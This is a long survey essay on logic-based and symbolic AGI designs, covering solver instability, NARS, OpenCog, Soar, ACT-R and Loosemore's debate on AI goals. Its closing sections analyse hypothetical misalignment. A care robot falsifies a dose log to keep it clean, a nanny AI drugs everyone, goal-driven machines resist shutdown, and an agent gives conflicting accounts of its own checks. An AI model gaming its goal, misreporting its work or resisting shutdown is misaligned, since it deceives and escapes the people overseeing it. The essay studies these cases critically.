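Löb's theorem prevents a machine from using its own logic to certify a replacement whose logic is equally strong. Engineers can still check the replacement with a stronger logic than either machine uses, although they then have to trust that logic without proof, as mathematicians do. The theorem therefore weakens the case for logical systems most when a machine changes itself without supervision, because the limits its first designers proved may no longer hold.

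Bill Hibbard argued in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that a proof-based agent still has to assume how likely various environments are and how reliable its own memory is. Even its valid proofs about the world depend on these assumptions, so they are no more reliable than another agent's statistics.

### The same question in a different order

The remaining evidence comes from programs that search for proofs every day. It concerns the hardest prediction, which is what conclusion a system will reach within a given time.

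Vampire has won many prizes in the annual competition for theorem provers. In *Vampire Getting Noisy* (2022), Suda called its search chaotic and studied it as a "Las Vegas" algorithm, a randomised algorithm whose answers are always right but whose running time depends on chance. According to *A Higher-Order Vampire* (2024), shuffling the input can change the running time dramatically, even though it does not affect what follows from the input. The competition's organisers shuffle the problems so that no program benefits from how they were written down. Vampire's developers adapted by running each search strategy several times on shuffled versions of a problem. A strategy that found a proof in half of its runs earned half a point, and the developers used these points to decide which strategies the prover should try. This improved its results, especially under short time limits.

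Most of the numbers concern a related kind of program, the SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which combines logical search with special methods for arithmetic and other subjects. Programmers use SMT solvers to prove that software is correct. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through a list and keeps track of an upper bound, raising it whenever it finds a larger number. To show that the bound is right, the solver has to prove that if it covers every number so far, it still does after one more. The solver assumes the opposite, that some number now exceeds the new bound. If that number came earlier, the old bound covered it, and the new bound is no lower. If it is the latest number, the new bound is at least as large by definition. Both cases contradict the assumption, so the claim holds.

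The full version of this small question is about 6,000 lines long, because the verification tool adds a large stock of axioms about lists and other standard objects. The solver chooses which axioms to use by rules of thumb that depend on order and naming. *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers* (2018) describes the result as "butterfly effects", in which a minor change to the input changes the verdict. For example, renaming a variable might cause a proof that previously worked to fail.

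Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, built a tool to measure this. It makes many variants of a question, all with the same meaning, and records how often the solver succeeds. They applied it to 17,043 questions from software verification. A year later, in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, the group traced 78% of the instability to irrelevant axioms in the question. This result puts a figure on Bar-Hillel's old doubt about relevance, since the extra axioms don't lead the solver to a false conclusion but can keep it from finding a proof.

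The newest measurements come from Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*. They ran 60,000 variants through the two leading solvers, Z3 and cvc5, changing only the order of the statements and limiting each run to twenty minutes. They measured instability by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the running times divided by their average. If nine orderings of a question take 10 seconds and a tenth takes 410, the average is 50 seconds, the standard deviation is 120 and the coefficient is 2.4. They called a question unstable when they were 95% confident that the coefficient was at least 1. Where some orderings ran out of time, they used the success rate instead, and called a question unstable if that rate was clearly not close to 0 or 100%.

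They took some questions at random and others from a "hard" group that had defeated at least one of the solvers. The proportions of unstable questions were:

| Source of the questions | cvc5, random | cvc5, hard | Z3, random | Z3, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking models of programs for errors | 6% | 9% | 8% | 29% |
| Annual solver competition | 6% | 12% | 5% | 14% |
| Tracing all paths through a program | 9% | 7% | 0% | 1% |

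Among questions that a solver always finished, those that took longer on average also varied more in solving time. This is a drawback for an AGI, whose questions would often be hard. But the instability might also be useful, because a better ordering can make a question much faster to solve. Some questions that took almost sixteen minutes in their original ordering took almost no time in their best one, and Evans and colleagues estimated that good ordering could cut Z3's time on hard model-checking questions by up to 38% on average.

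Good tools can limit this instability. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports tests on projects written for Verus, a verification tool that gives the solver relatively little irrelevant material. In one project all 363 questions were stable. In another, 1,458 of 1,472 were stable, five were unstable and nine were unsolvable. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues suspect that much of the instability comes from fixable engineering faults. They may be right. The theorem of Church and Turing rules out a general time limit for finding proofs, but it does not require the order of the statements to matter as much as it does.

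These results do not change the limits on a system's conclusions as long as the solver has no bugs, but that cannot be assumed. Vampire's developers wrote in *Testing a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover* (2017) that it is very easy to introduce unsoundness when adding a feature, especially in code that rarely runs. Z3 has about 519,000 lines of code and cvc5 about 358,000, and researchers have found bugs in such solvers. Although these programs follow readable logical rules, Shah and colleagues list opacity first among their drawbacks, because users find it hard to understand why a solver succeeds or fails. The problem is stated in clear symbols, but heuristics within a very large body of code determine how the solver handles it.

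Their own solver, Sundance, has 13,612 lines of code and produces a proof for every claim it establishes. A separate program can check these proofs, which restores the guarantee without requiring anyone to trust the solver. On a set of Verus questions not used in its development, Sundance solved 86.7% within ten seconds, compared with 90.5% for cvc5 and 82.7% for Z3 when Z3 also had to produce proofs. Within a minute, Sundance solved 90.2%, compared with 95.3% for cvc5 and 97.7% for Z3. The simpler, more checkable solver is therefore somewhat less capable, though the gap is smaller than one might expect.

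Being able to check a proof does not help anyone predict whether the solver will find one in time. If a robot acts only on proofs, the solver's instability mostly affects whether it acts. To learn how often the care robot would fail to prove in time that Ann may have her tablet, the care home would have to run the robot on thousands of shuffled versions of its knowledge base and count the failures, much as it would test a neural network.

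## 1995–2026: General-intelligence designs that relax the rules

A care robot that acts only on proofs does nothing if its search for a proof runs out of time. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has spent three decades developing the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which always tries to answer with the knowledge and time it has and may revise its answer later. He set out the design in his 1995 doctoral thesis.

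Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, listed the conditions such a machine must expect. Its processing power and memory are fixed, and new tasks can arrive at any moment with their own deadlines. The tasks may contain anything its language can express, including facts that contradict earlier ones. Any statement in NARS may therefore have to change, so none can be an axiom. Wang (2025), in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, described the essence of intelligence as adapting to an environment under these conditions.

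### Two numbers for every statement

NARS stores its knowledge in a formal language called Narsese, whose basic statement, S → P, means roughly that S is a kind of P. Each statement carries two numbers. If the machine has w pieces of evidence about a statement, and w+ of them are favourable, then:

- f = w+ / w
- c = w / (w + k)

The frequency, f, is the favourable share of the evidence. The confidence, c, is the amount of evidence so far divided by the total after k more pieces have come in, and NARS normally sets k to 1. One case gives a confidence of 0.5, and ten cases give about 0.91. Confidence would reach 1 only with infinitely many cases.

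Say the care robot has identified ten pills from a blue tray, nine of them sedatives. It has also seen residents take ten sedatives, eight of which made them drowsy. It then holds two statements:

1. blue-tray pill → sedative (f = 0.9, c = 0.91)
2. sedative → cause of drowsiness (f = 0.8, c = 0.91)

The deduction rule combines them into "blue-tray pill → cause of drowsiness", using f = f1 × f2 and c = f1 × f2 × c1 × c2. The frequency is 0.72 and the confidence is 0.72 × 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.60. One and a half direct observations would give the same confidence, although each premise rests on ten. Loosemore's list left open what value a conclusion should get from premises valued at 0.9 and 0.8, and this rule is one answer. It also lowers the confidence at every step, so the conclusion of a hundred-step argument of the kind Cyc produces would have visibly low confidence.

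By the classical standard, this inference does not preserve truth. Both premises can be accurate while the conclusion is false, for instance if the blue tray holds a mild brand and all eight drowsy residents had taken a different one. Wang gave up the classical standard because a machine open to new evidence could never meet it. He measures truth against the machine's past experience and counts a rule as valid if the numbers on its conclusion correctly summarise the evidence in its premises. He calls such rules "truth-preserving" only in this sense, and accepts that later evidence may overturn their conclusions. If f and c were exactly 1 in both premises, the rule would become an ordinary sound step of classical logic, but nothing learned from experience reaches those values.

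This standard allows inferences that are invalid in classical logic. McDermott had complained that a robot which finds Ann drowsy beside an empty bottle of sedatives cannot deduce an overdose. NARS can infer one by abduction, which reasons from a sign to a possible explanation. From "overdose victim → drowsy" and "ann → drowsy", both with f = 1 and c = 0.9, it derives "ann → overdose victim" with f = 1 and a confidence of 0.81 / 1.81, or 0.45. The empty bottle yields the same conclusion with the same confidence. A revision rule then adds the evidence for the two together, raising the confidence to 0.62. The revision rule applies only to judgments based on separate evidence, a condition MYCIN's formula lacked when it counted a copied remark twice. Abduction would also yield the conclusion that Ann has just woken up, with a confidence of 0.45, since that explains drowsiness equally well.

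Revision also handles contradictions. Suppose one nurse enters that Ann has a prescription for aspirin, another enters that she does not, and both entries have a confidence of 0.9. NARS merges them into one statement with a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.95. Its basic rules combine only statements that share a term, so the contradiction implies nothing about Bob and morphine. But the merged numbers would suit a coin that lands heads half the time, whereas a doctor either prescribed the aspirin or didn't. You also can't tell from the numbers which nurse to ask.

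### The same question on a different day

In NARS, a term's meaning consists of the relations the system has found between it and other terms. Wang's example is "bird", which means nothing to the system until it receives a statement such as "bird → animal", and gains meaning with each further statement. If the care robot learns that Ann is a resident, and then that she is allergic to penicillin, the meaning of "ann" changes twice. English speakers attach their own meanings to these words, and Wang accepts that those may never match the system's.

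He thought this also answered Harnad's puzzle about learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. NARS gets its relations from interacting with an environment, even if that environment only sends it sentences, and the meaning of the arrow is built in, so the system does not start from nothing. This explains how "ann" can have a definite role inside the machine, but not what connects the name to the woman in room 12.

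NARS never uses a term's whole meaning at once. It repeatedly picks a concept, a task and a stored statement, favouring those with high priority, and performs one inference step (Wang, 2021, *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*). According to the project page *Memory and Control*, an item's priority depends mainly on its origin, intrinsic quality, past usefulness and relevance to the current context. If the robot has one second to decide whether Ann may have penicillin, it will probably reach the fact about her allergy if it has spent the morning recording allergies, but may answer before reaching it if it has spent the morning delivering laundry.

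Wang acknowledges that NARS may give different results when given the same problem twice. This goes further than the instability of theorem provers, because in NARS the order of events can change the answer itself, and by Wang's standard both answers may be valid. To predict what a NARS robot will say, an engineer needs to know its history as well as its stored statements. Tracing how it reached an answer is easier, because every step has identifiable premises and a known formula.

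### How well NARS works

In *NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition*, Kilic and Wang applied the system to well-known puzzles about human reasoning. In one of these, Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only E and 7 can refute the rule, yet many people choose E and 4. Choosing 4 is a mistake in classical logic, where only counterexamples affect whether a general rule is true. In NARS, confirming cases also count as evidence, so turning over the 4 has some use. Such reinterpretations make NARS more plausible as an account of human reasoning, but they explain results that psychologists already had.

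A larger exercise also falls short of a test. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, assembled 1,000 short reasoning problems in English that take one to nine steps. One problem gives premises about Jasiah's love of drawings and asks whether Jasiah is innovative. The premises do not settle that, so the right answer is "uncertain". A program translated each problem from first-order logic into Narsese, and a version of NARS called ONA ran for 20 cycles before it received the question. An answer with a frequency of at least 0.5 counted as "true", and one with a frequency of at most 0.05 counted as "false". Anything else, including no answer, counted as "uncertain".

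Gabriel and Wang kept a problem only if ONA got it right, so the collection can't be used to measure ONA's success rate. On the "uncertain" problems, the system could pass by finding nothing. The translation also distorts some rules. "If A, then B or C" becomes the two rules "if A, then B" and "if A, then C", so a robot told that an alarm means Ann or Bob needs help would conclude from an alarm that both need help.

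Goals have caused a subtler problem. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that has learned two things about a button. Pressing it while a light is on leads to pain with a frequency of 0.7, and pressing it in general leads to no pain with a frequency of 0.9. NARS researchers usually express the wish to avoid pain as the goal "no pain". The system reasons backwards from a goal to whatever tends to bring it about, so it adopts the goal of pressing the button, although not pressing it would be just as painless. When the light comes on, the first fact supports a goal of not pressing, but 0.9 is higher than 0.7, so the system may press anyway.

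Xu traces the fault to a notation that could mean either pursuing the absence of pain or avoiding pain, and proposes a separate kind of sentence, the anti-goal, for avoiding pain. Everyone could read the original goal, but the researchers read it one way while the inference rule used it another. This is a hazard for any design whose safety depends on people reading its goals.

### OpenCog: one graph for everything

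Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has pursued general intelligence through a series of programs: Webmind from 1997, Novamente from 2001 and OpenCog from 2008. OpenCog keeps its knowledge in a single graph of typed atoms. Some atoms are nodes, such as the concept "sedative". Others are links, which can express whole propositions, such as that blue-tray pills are sedatives. Links can also connect other links, so the graph can record that Ann's daughter knows that Ann takes aspirin.

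Several methods work on this graph, including logical inference, clustering and a procedure that evolves small programs. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, hopes for "cognitive synergy", in which one method's intermediate results help another when it gets stuck.

The logical part, probabilistic logic networks (PLN), attaches a strength and a confidence to each link. The strength is a probability, so deduction has to allow for the pills that aren't sedatives. Let s(AB) be the share of blue-tray pills that are sedatives and s(BC) the share of sedatives that cause drowsiness, and let s(B) and s(C) be the shares of all pills in the home that are sedatives and that cause drowsiness. Then:

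s(AC) = s(AB) × s(BC) + (1 – s(AB)) × (s(C) – s(B) × s(BC)) / (1 – s(B))

If the two values are again 0.9 and 0.8, and 30% of all pills are sedatives and 40% cause drowsiness, the first part of the formula gives 0.72, as in NARS. The fraction at the end, about 0.23, is the chance that a non-sedative causes drowsiness. It applies to the one blue-tray pill in ten that is not a sedative, which brings the total to 0.74. If only two blue-tray pills in ten were sedatives, PLN would give 0.34 and NARS 0.16, though NARS would attach a confidence of only 0.13. The PLN figure assumes that sedatives and non-sedatives in the blue tray cause drowsiness as often as they do elsewhere. It also requires the overall shares, which a robot may not know. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) finds that when those shares are unknown, multiplying strength by confidence often gives similar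 results in the two systems.

Each atom also has a short-term importance, which governs how much processor time it gets, and a long-term importance, which governs whether it stays in memory. Importance spreads along links, so a question about Ann makes facts about her more likely to come up. A concept may also exist only as a "map", a group of atoms that tend to become important together, which nearly breaks the rule of clear atoms. Some atoms contain executable code, so their names do not show what they will do. Of the designs in this section, OpenCog departs furthest from the ban on hidden machinery.

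Goertzel wrote in 2021 that his systems had supported some narrow applications, and that the experiments towards general intelligence had aimed more at understanding than at impressive results. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor, rewritten mostly from scratch. Its programming language, MeTTa, is meant for programs that modify themselves.

### What Hyperon has shown

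OmegaClaw, the first Hyperon product that an ordinary person could chat with, appeared in 2026. Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes it as an agent in which a language model handles the conversation and Hyperon's graph supplies memory and a thin layer of symbolic reasoning. According to the agent, that layer includes Wang's logic. Goertzel's evidence is a dialogue with one such agent, named Max Botnick.

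Goertzel had used several language models to write a 30-page paper arguing that honesty usually benefits minds that can inspect and modify themselves. The agent objected that the argument depended on such a mind being able to detect its own false beliefs. It cited an earlier audit of seven beliefs about itself, which found that five were inflated. It had not noticed this because the contrary evidence was in other contexts. It proposed compulsory checks across contexts. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem on the subject.

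The objection was good, but the dialogue is weak evidence for the design. Goertzel did not give the paper to the same language model without the symbolic layer, so it is unclear which of the two produced the objection. The agent's accounts also conflict. It first credited a colleague's challenge with exposing the inflated beliefs, then later reported that the colleague had caught two of the seven. The post's subtitle says the agent reprogrammed itself in response, but when Goertzel asked a few days later, the agent replied that the new checks were built and not yet running in its continuous loop. Goertzel reports no benchmark. He writes that the agent is not human-level AGI and still lacks sophisticated control of inference and the ability to create concepts.

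### Soar and ACT-R: rules with numbers attached

Two older designs, Soar and ACT-R, came out of psychology as much as logic. Allen Newell developed Soar in the 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Loosemore saw Newell's early planning programs as the source of Canonical Logical AI's goal system. John Anderson, a psychologist who also worked at Carnegie Mellon with Newell, developed ACT-R as a model of human thinking. Both combine symbolic facts with if-then rules that lead to actions.

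Some of Soar's rules propose actions, and others express preferences among them. Suppose Ann asks for her tablet just as Bob falls over, and no rule ranks the two responses. Soar then reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal of choosing between them. If it works out that falls come first, it stores the result as a new rule, called a chunk, so it doesn't have to work this out again. Later versions also learn numerical preferences from rewards and give memories an activation value. Researchers used Soar to redo part of the computer-configuration work of DEC's program XCON, and in 1997 Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise.

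ACT-R has a more explicit theory of which facts come to mind. If a system has used a fact n times, and t1 to tn are the times that have passed since each use, the fact's base-level activation is:

B = ln(t1^–d + t2^–d + … + tn^–d)

The decay rate, d, is normally 0.5, so each use counts for less as time passes, and frequent use raises the total. Anderson and Lael Schooler found in 1991 that words in newspaper headlines recur in roughly this pattern, which suggests that human memory keeps the information a person is likely to need readily available.

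Suppose the care robot used ACT-R's memory. It looked up Ann's room number 100, 400 and 10,000 seconds ago, which gives that fact an activation of ln(0.1 + 0.05 + 0.01), or –1.8. Someone entered her penicillin allergy once, a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) ago, which gives ln(0.001), or –6.9. If facts below –4 usually can't be retrieved, the robot remembers the room and forgets the allergy. But ACT-R also adds activation from whatever the system is attending to. If thinking about Ann and penicillin adds 3.5, the allergy rises to –3.4 and the robot will probably remember it. A little random noise makes the outcome probabilistic.

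Whether this is hidden machinery depends on what one compares it with. A published formula computes base-level activation from time stamps, and Loosemore's condition allows time stamps. Activation that spreads from one symbol to another is more doubtful, because the word "allergy" does not show that the fact will be retrieved only when certain other symbols are active. Still, the process operates on the memory as a whole, not inside the atoms, and an engineer with a log of past uses can calculate everything except the noise. Much like Cyc's special reasoning modules, ACT-R therefore keeps to the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose, since reading the stored facts does not reveal which of them the system will use.

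ACT-R models forget by design because they are meant to reproduce people's speed and errors in tasks such as learning lists, mental arithmetic and driving. The same forgetting would be a defect in a robot that hands out drugs. Anderson's theory also shaped tutoring programs for school algebra.

The table compares the designs with the four rules.

| | NARS | OpenCog and Hyperon | Soar | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
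| Clear atoms | Terms have readable names, but their meanings change with experience | Mostly readable, but a concept may be a group of atoms | Readable symbols | Readable symbols |
| Propositional knowledge | Yes, with frequency and confidence | Yes, with probabilities, alongside programs | Facts, plus rules that lead to actions | Facts, plus rules that lead to actions |
| Truth-preserving inference | Only relative to past evidence | No; rests on assumptions about what is typical | No guarantee; rules choose actions | No guarantee, and recall may fail |
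| No hidden internal machinery | Public formulas, but priorities decide which relations count | Atoms may contain code, and attention spreads | Mostly kept; later versions learn numerical preferences | Kept in wording; activation decides which facts are available |
| Tried on | Puzzles from psychology; 1,000 problems chosen because it solved them | Narrow applications; one published dialogue for Hyperon's agent | Computer configuration; simulated pilots | Human memory, arithmetic and driving; theory used in algebra tutors |

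Soar and ACT-R, the two designs with the longest record of practical tasks, use clear symbols but don't guarantee that their inferences preserve truth. People also chose tasks to suit these systems and wrote most of their rules, so the systems' success doesn't show that giving up the guarantee helps.

### Proposals that put logic back at the centre

Other researchers still want to build general intelligence around readable symbols and explicit reasoning. Majkić (2026), in *Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Many-sorted Intensional FOL*, proposes robots that do their deliberate reasoning in an enriched first-order logic with four truth values: true, false, unknown and inconsistent. If two entries about Ann's prescription conflicted, the statement about her prescription would be marked inconsistent, and the conflict would not affect the rest of the knowledge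 base.

The logic also treats propositions as objects that can differ even when they are always true together, so a robot could know that a triangle is equilateral without yet knowing that it is equiangular. This solves the problem of Ann's daughter and the two names for aspirin. The symbol "I" stands for the robot's main program, so the robot can store statements about its own knowledge, such as that it cannot lift an object with its present grip.

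Majkić calculates probabilities for statements whose value is unknown by maximum entropy, which assumes nothing beyond what the known facts require. The robot considers every way of assigning the four values (true, false, unknown and inconsistent) to these statements. If the known facts are the only constraints, each assignment gets the same probability. If nothing is recorded about a door, "the door is closed" therefore has a one-quarter probability of being true. Somebody has to supply further constraints to get a figure such as the 82% in one of Majkić's examples.

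Majkić also concludes that such robots cannot become a danger to people, because every plan must satisfy fixed axioms before the robot acts. But neural networks supply the robot's perceptions, so a plan based on a misread label could still pass the check. Majkić compares the design with Soar and with language models by listing features, such as whether a system has an explicit symbol for itself, and describes his own model as "still theoretical".

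In *Beyond the Black Box*, Hu (2025), a student at Tongji University in Shanghai, wants to build general intelligence from "Logical Atoms" and two operations. Comparison determines whether two things are the same or different. Pointing leads from one atom to another, as from "smoke" to "fire", "toxic" and "rising". Hu also wrote and ran some code. To choose an action, the program multiplies each basic value, such as survival or knowledge, by how relevant the action is to it, and adds up the results.

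In one test, a hungry scholar escaping a fire could carry out either some scientific notes or some canned food. The program scored the notes 20.80 and the food 0.80, and printed every path that contributed to the scores. In the other test, the program faced alien life forms whose overall similarity to life on Earth was 0.106, and chose to monitor them from a distance. Hu concludes that the first test confirms a human-level ability to weigh complex trade-offs. But the result depends on the basic values and links in the program. If the designer had given personal survival enough weight, the same program would have saved the food and printed an equally complete explanation. The test shows that people can trace the program's choices to their sources, but not that the choices are good.

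Pointing also repeats a fault that McDermott criticised in 1976. Hu uses the same operation to link smoke to fire, which is its cause, and smoke to toxic, which is its property. A program that follows such links has no truth-preserving rule for deciding what it may conclude. Activation spreads through the whole network in parallel, without a central controller, so a large version might be as hard to predict as the neural networks Hu wants to replace.

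Hu proposes to write between 100 and 500 core atoms by hand, take more from existing databases, and have language models extract further facts from text. Cyc's staff checked every entry, but under Hu's plan language models would write much of the readable library, and people would have to decide how much of it to check. Hu writes in the conclusion that the design remains "at a conceptual stage".

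## 2007–2026: Loosemore's objections to logic-based designs

Richard Loosemore taught mathematics at Wells College in New York State and wrote on cognitive science. He compiled the list behind the four rules to attack the designs that follow them. In 2007 he had already argued that such designs would probably never become intelligent. In 2014 he argued that the best-known warnings about intelligent machines assume a logical design that contradicts itself.

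### Tangled mechanisms

In some systems, such as ant colonies, many interacting parts produce overall regularities that nobody can derive from the rules the parts follow. Loosemore called this a global-local disconnect, and in 2007 he argued that minds have it too, at least in part. He offered no proof because he thought the disconnect made proof impossible.

If Loosemore was right, designers cannot decide how an intelligent machine should behave and then work back to the rules that would produce that behaviour. He wanted researchers to build and test large numbers of systems instead, and to find by experiment how rules and behaviour are connected. *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (Loosemore, 2013) applied the same reasoning to psychology. He argued that if each research group looks for the best model of its own small part of the mind, the models will never join into one theory.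 He proposed software that generates families of models and looks for those that fit together.

The argument applies most directly to the rule against hidden internal machinery. That rule is meant to stop parts from interacting in ways nobody can foresee, and Loosemore suspected that intelligence depends on such interactions.

In March 2008 a blogger accepted most of Loosemore's argument but denied that unpredictability counts against logic, since systems that reason logically are already hard to predict. A planner that chooses among ten actions at each of twelve steps has a trillion possible plans and can't safely rule out many of them. If its engineers could predict the best plan without searching, they wouldn't need the planner. The blogger conceded that a general intelligence could never search thoroughly and would need approximations everywhere. Good approximations seldom follow from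 the statement of a problem, so finding them might require experiment. A commenter added that people had known since Turing that nobody can predict in general what a program will do, yet programmers still write programs that work.

Loosemore replied that his claim was about mechanisms, not the difficulty of planning. The low-level parts of systems that people call complex, he wrote, tend to be "tangled and nonlinear", meaning they depend on one another in ways no clean equation captures. He thought every proposal for a general intelligence moves towards such parts once its designers explain how the system learns and develops. He also expected a working design to need a few mechanisms that make no sense at the level of thoughts and concepts. Nobody could deduce them beforehand or explain afterwards why they work, but without them no amount of adjustment would bring the system up to human level.

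He added that researchers who ignored the problem would never see clear evidence of their mistake, only slow progress and a series of abandoned projects, which is what he saw in the previous fifty years of AI. This makes the argument hard to test, because slow progress would also follow if computers were too small or if typing in knowledge took too long. Cyc's history fits all three explanations. The argument also relies on a resemblance between brains and systems such as ant colonies, which both have tangled parts, but brains were the only example of general intelligence anyone had.

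### The Game of Life

The rule against hidden machinery is supposed to make a system predictable, and a well-known mathematical game shows how far it can do so. The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, and Martin Gardner made it famous in a *Scientific American* column in 1970. The game takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and one sentence of logic gives all its rules:

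Alive(c, t + 1) if and only if exactly three of c's eight neighbours are alive at t, or c is alive at t and exactly two of them are.

This has the same form as Reiter's successor-state axioms, and it obeys all four rules. Each atom stands for a particular cell, a moment or the property of being alive. The knowledge consists of propositions, the inference from one step to the next is sound, and a cell contains only its state.

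Small patterns are easy to follow. In a row of three live cells, the middle one has two live neighbours and survives, while each end has only one and dies. The cells directly above and below the middle each have three live neighbours, so they come alive. The row becomes a column, then a row again at the next step.

The R-pentomino, a pattern of five cells that fits in a three-by-three square, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into 116 live cells, 30 of which belong to gliders, small patterns that move away across the grid forever. None of this is apparent from the rule. Conway conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, but before the end of 1970 a group at MIT led by Bill Gosper found one that emits a new glider every 30 steps. Conway and others later showed that streams of gliders can carry out any computation. A general method for determining whether a pattern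 ever dies out could therefore be used to determine whether any program ever stops, which Turing showed no general method can do.

Some things remain predictable. Live cells can't spread by more than one cell per step, so after 1,000 steps every live cell lies within 1,000 cells of the starting pattern. Anyone can check a single step by hand. The rule against hidden machinery helps people read the parts and prove limits, but it doesn't let them foresee the outcome.

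Life also weakens Loosemore's 2007 argument. Its cells are thoroughly tangled, since each depends on neighbours that depend on it, yet one readable sentence describes them. A logician could describe a neural network in the same way, with one axiom per unit for calculating its activity from that of the others. The inference would be sound and nothing would be hidden. But nobody could learn anything about Ann from a sentence about the activity of unit 5,012, so the description breaks the rule of clear atoms. If intelligence does need tangled mechanisms, requiring clear atoms is probably a bigger obstacle than banning hidden machinery.

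### The nanny with the dopamine drip

Loosemore's 2014 argument concerns the goals of Canonical Logical AI, which follows the four rules and also has explicit goals and a utility function to maximise. He took his main example from Gary Marcus, who had written in 2012 that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Muehlhauser had similarly described a machine that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Steve Omohundro, another writer on AI risk, had predicted that goal-driven machines would resist being switched off and seize resources unless their designers took special care.

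Loosemore thought that all these stories rely on what he called the doctrine of logical infallibility. A machine that follows it can hold uncertain beliefs, but once it has reached a conclusion it never considers that its own reasoning may have gone wrong. His argument can be set out in seven steps:

1. The nanny is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. Its goal is to maximise human happiness, and its reasoning leads to the plan of putting everyone on a drip.
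3. People, including its programmers, tell it that the plan is a mistake. This is strong evidence that its reasoning went wrong.
4. Anything so intelligent knows that it can err. Its abstract symbols have blurred meanings, facts change, its probabilities contain errors, updates to its reasoning engine have side effects, and it often has to cut a search short.
5. Its design makes it treat its conclusions as beyond doubt, so it goes ahead anyway. This is the doctrine.
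6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, and no coherent intelligence could tolerate the contradiction.
7. The nanny is therefore not a realistic danger. It would notice the fault and change its own design.

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an expanded version from 2015, Loosemore added a second way for the nanny to fail. If it can ignore overwhelming evidence about the drip, it has presumably ignored evidence throughout its development, so it would never have become superintelligent. He also cited the lesson from introductory courses that a contradiction spreads through a logical system and ruins it.

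That lesson is about explosion, which requires a sentence and its negation in the same knowledge base. The nanny believes the sentence "My reasoning can go wrong", but the doctrine, as Loosemore describes it, is a way of behaving. He called it an implicit belief because the machine acts *as though* its planner were always right. If the designers wrote the doctrine down as a sentence, he would be correct about the contradiction, and Löb's theorem shows how the system would break. But a machine can carry out its plans without storing that sentence, just as a surgeon can operate while believing that surgeons make mistakes. The contradiction in step 6 therefore doesn't follow from steps 4 and 5 by logic alone.

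### Believing and wanting

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reader's reply to the essay, argues that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser do not hold the doctrine. On this reading of Yudkowsky, the nanny listens to the protests, understands them and comes to believe that its programmers now regard the goal as an error. It goes ahead with the drip anyway because they programmed it to make humans happy, not to do what they want.

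In the care robot example from the beginning, the robot's goal is a log with no missed doses, and Ann has refused her tablet. If the robot tries to persuade her, it succeeds eight times in ten, and the log is then clean. If it falsifies the entry, the log is clean 99 times in 100. With a utility of 1 for a clean log and 0 for any other, the robot compares expected utilities of 0.8 and 0.99 and falsifies the entry. Even if the designers then explain that they care about the tablets and not the log, and the robot believes them completely, it still falsifies the entry because the calculation doesn't include what they care about.

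The result changes if the goal itself refers to what the designers meant. Let p be the probability the robot assigns to their having meant the tablets. Persuasion still scores 0.8, because it succeeds eight times in ten under either meaning. Falsifying the log serves only the other meaning, so it scores 0.99 × (1 – p). Once p exceeds about 0.19, the robot talks to Ann. Both versions of the robot use the same logic and maximise expected utility, and only their goals differ. The second robot still has a fixed instruction to do what its designers meant. One commenter made the general point that if a machine can change its mind about what to value, the process by which it does so is its real, fixed value.

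Rob Bensinger had explained in 2013, in reply to an earlier article by Loosemore, why such a goal may be hard to write. A superintelligence would understand what people meant better than they do themselves. But its programmers have to write the goal into an early, much simpler version that doesn't yet understand them, before the superintelligence exists to help. Later versions inherit what they wrote. If their definition of "what we meant" is slightly wrong, the superintelligence can see the error but has no reason to correct it.

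Loosemore protested that Bensinger had answered an argument he hadn't made. He had argued that a machine this incoherent about happiness would be just as incoherent about everything else, including how to outwit people who want to unplug it, not that a machine which misunderstands an instruction must be too stupid to be dangerous. His example was a gardening machine whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planner insists on using a flamethrower, although the machine knows this will burn the strawberries to charcoal.

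That machine really would be stupid, because its plan defeats its own goal. The drip, however, achieves the nanny's goal as the programmers wrote it. A planner could reject every self-defeating plan, including the flamethrower, and still choose the drip, so a machine can be foolish about what people want and still be good at getting things done.

Another commenter then separated two versions of the doctrine. A machine might do something foolish because it thinks it is right, or it might see that the act is foolish and be compelled to do it anyway. Loosemore saw no substantial difference and said he had meant something close to the second. He also agreed that some planners would behave as the warnings describe. He wasn't worried, because he expected them to behave so erratically that they would never learn enough to outsmart anyone. This is a claim about which designs can become capable, and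 the contradiction in step 6 no longer supports it.

Some commenters who rejected the doctrine also doubted the warnings. One thought Bensinger had shown how a fairly specific design would behave, but not that this behaviour was universal or even likely. Loosemore also reported that Omohundro had accepted at the 2014 workshop that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were discussing.

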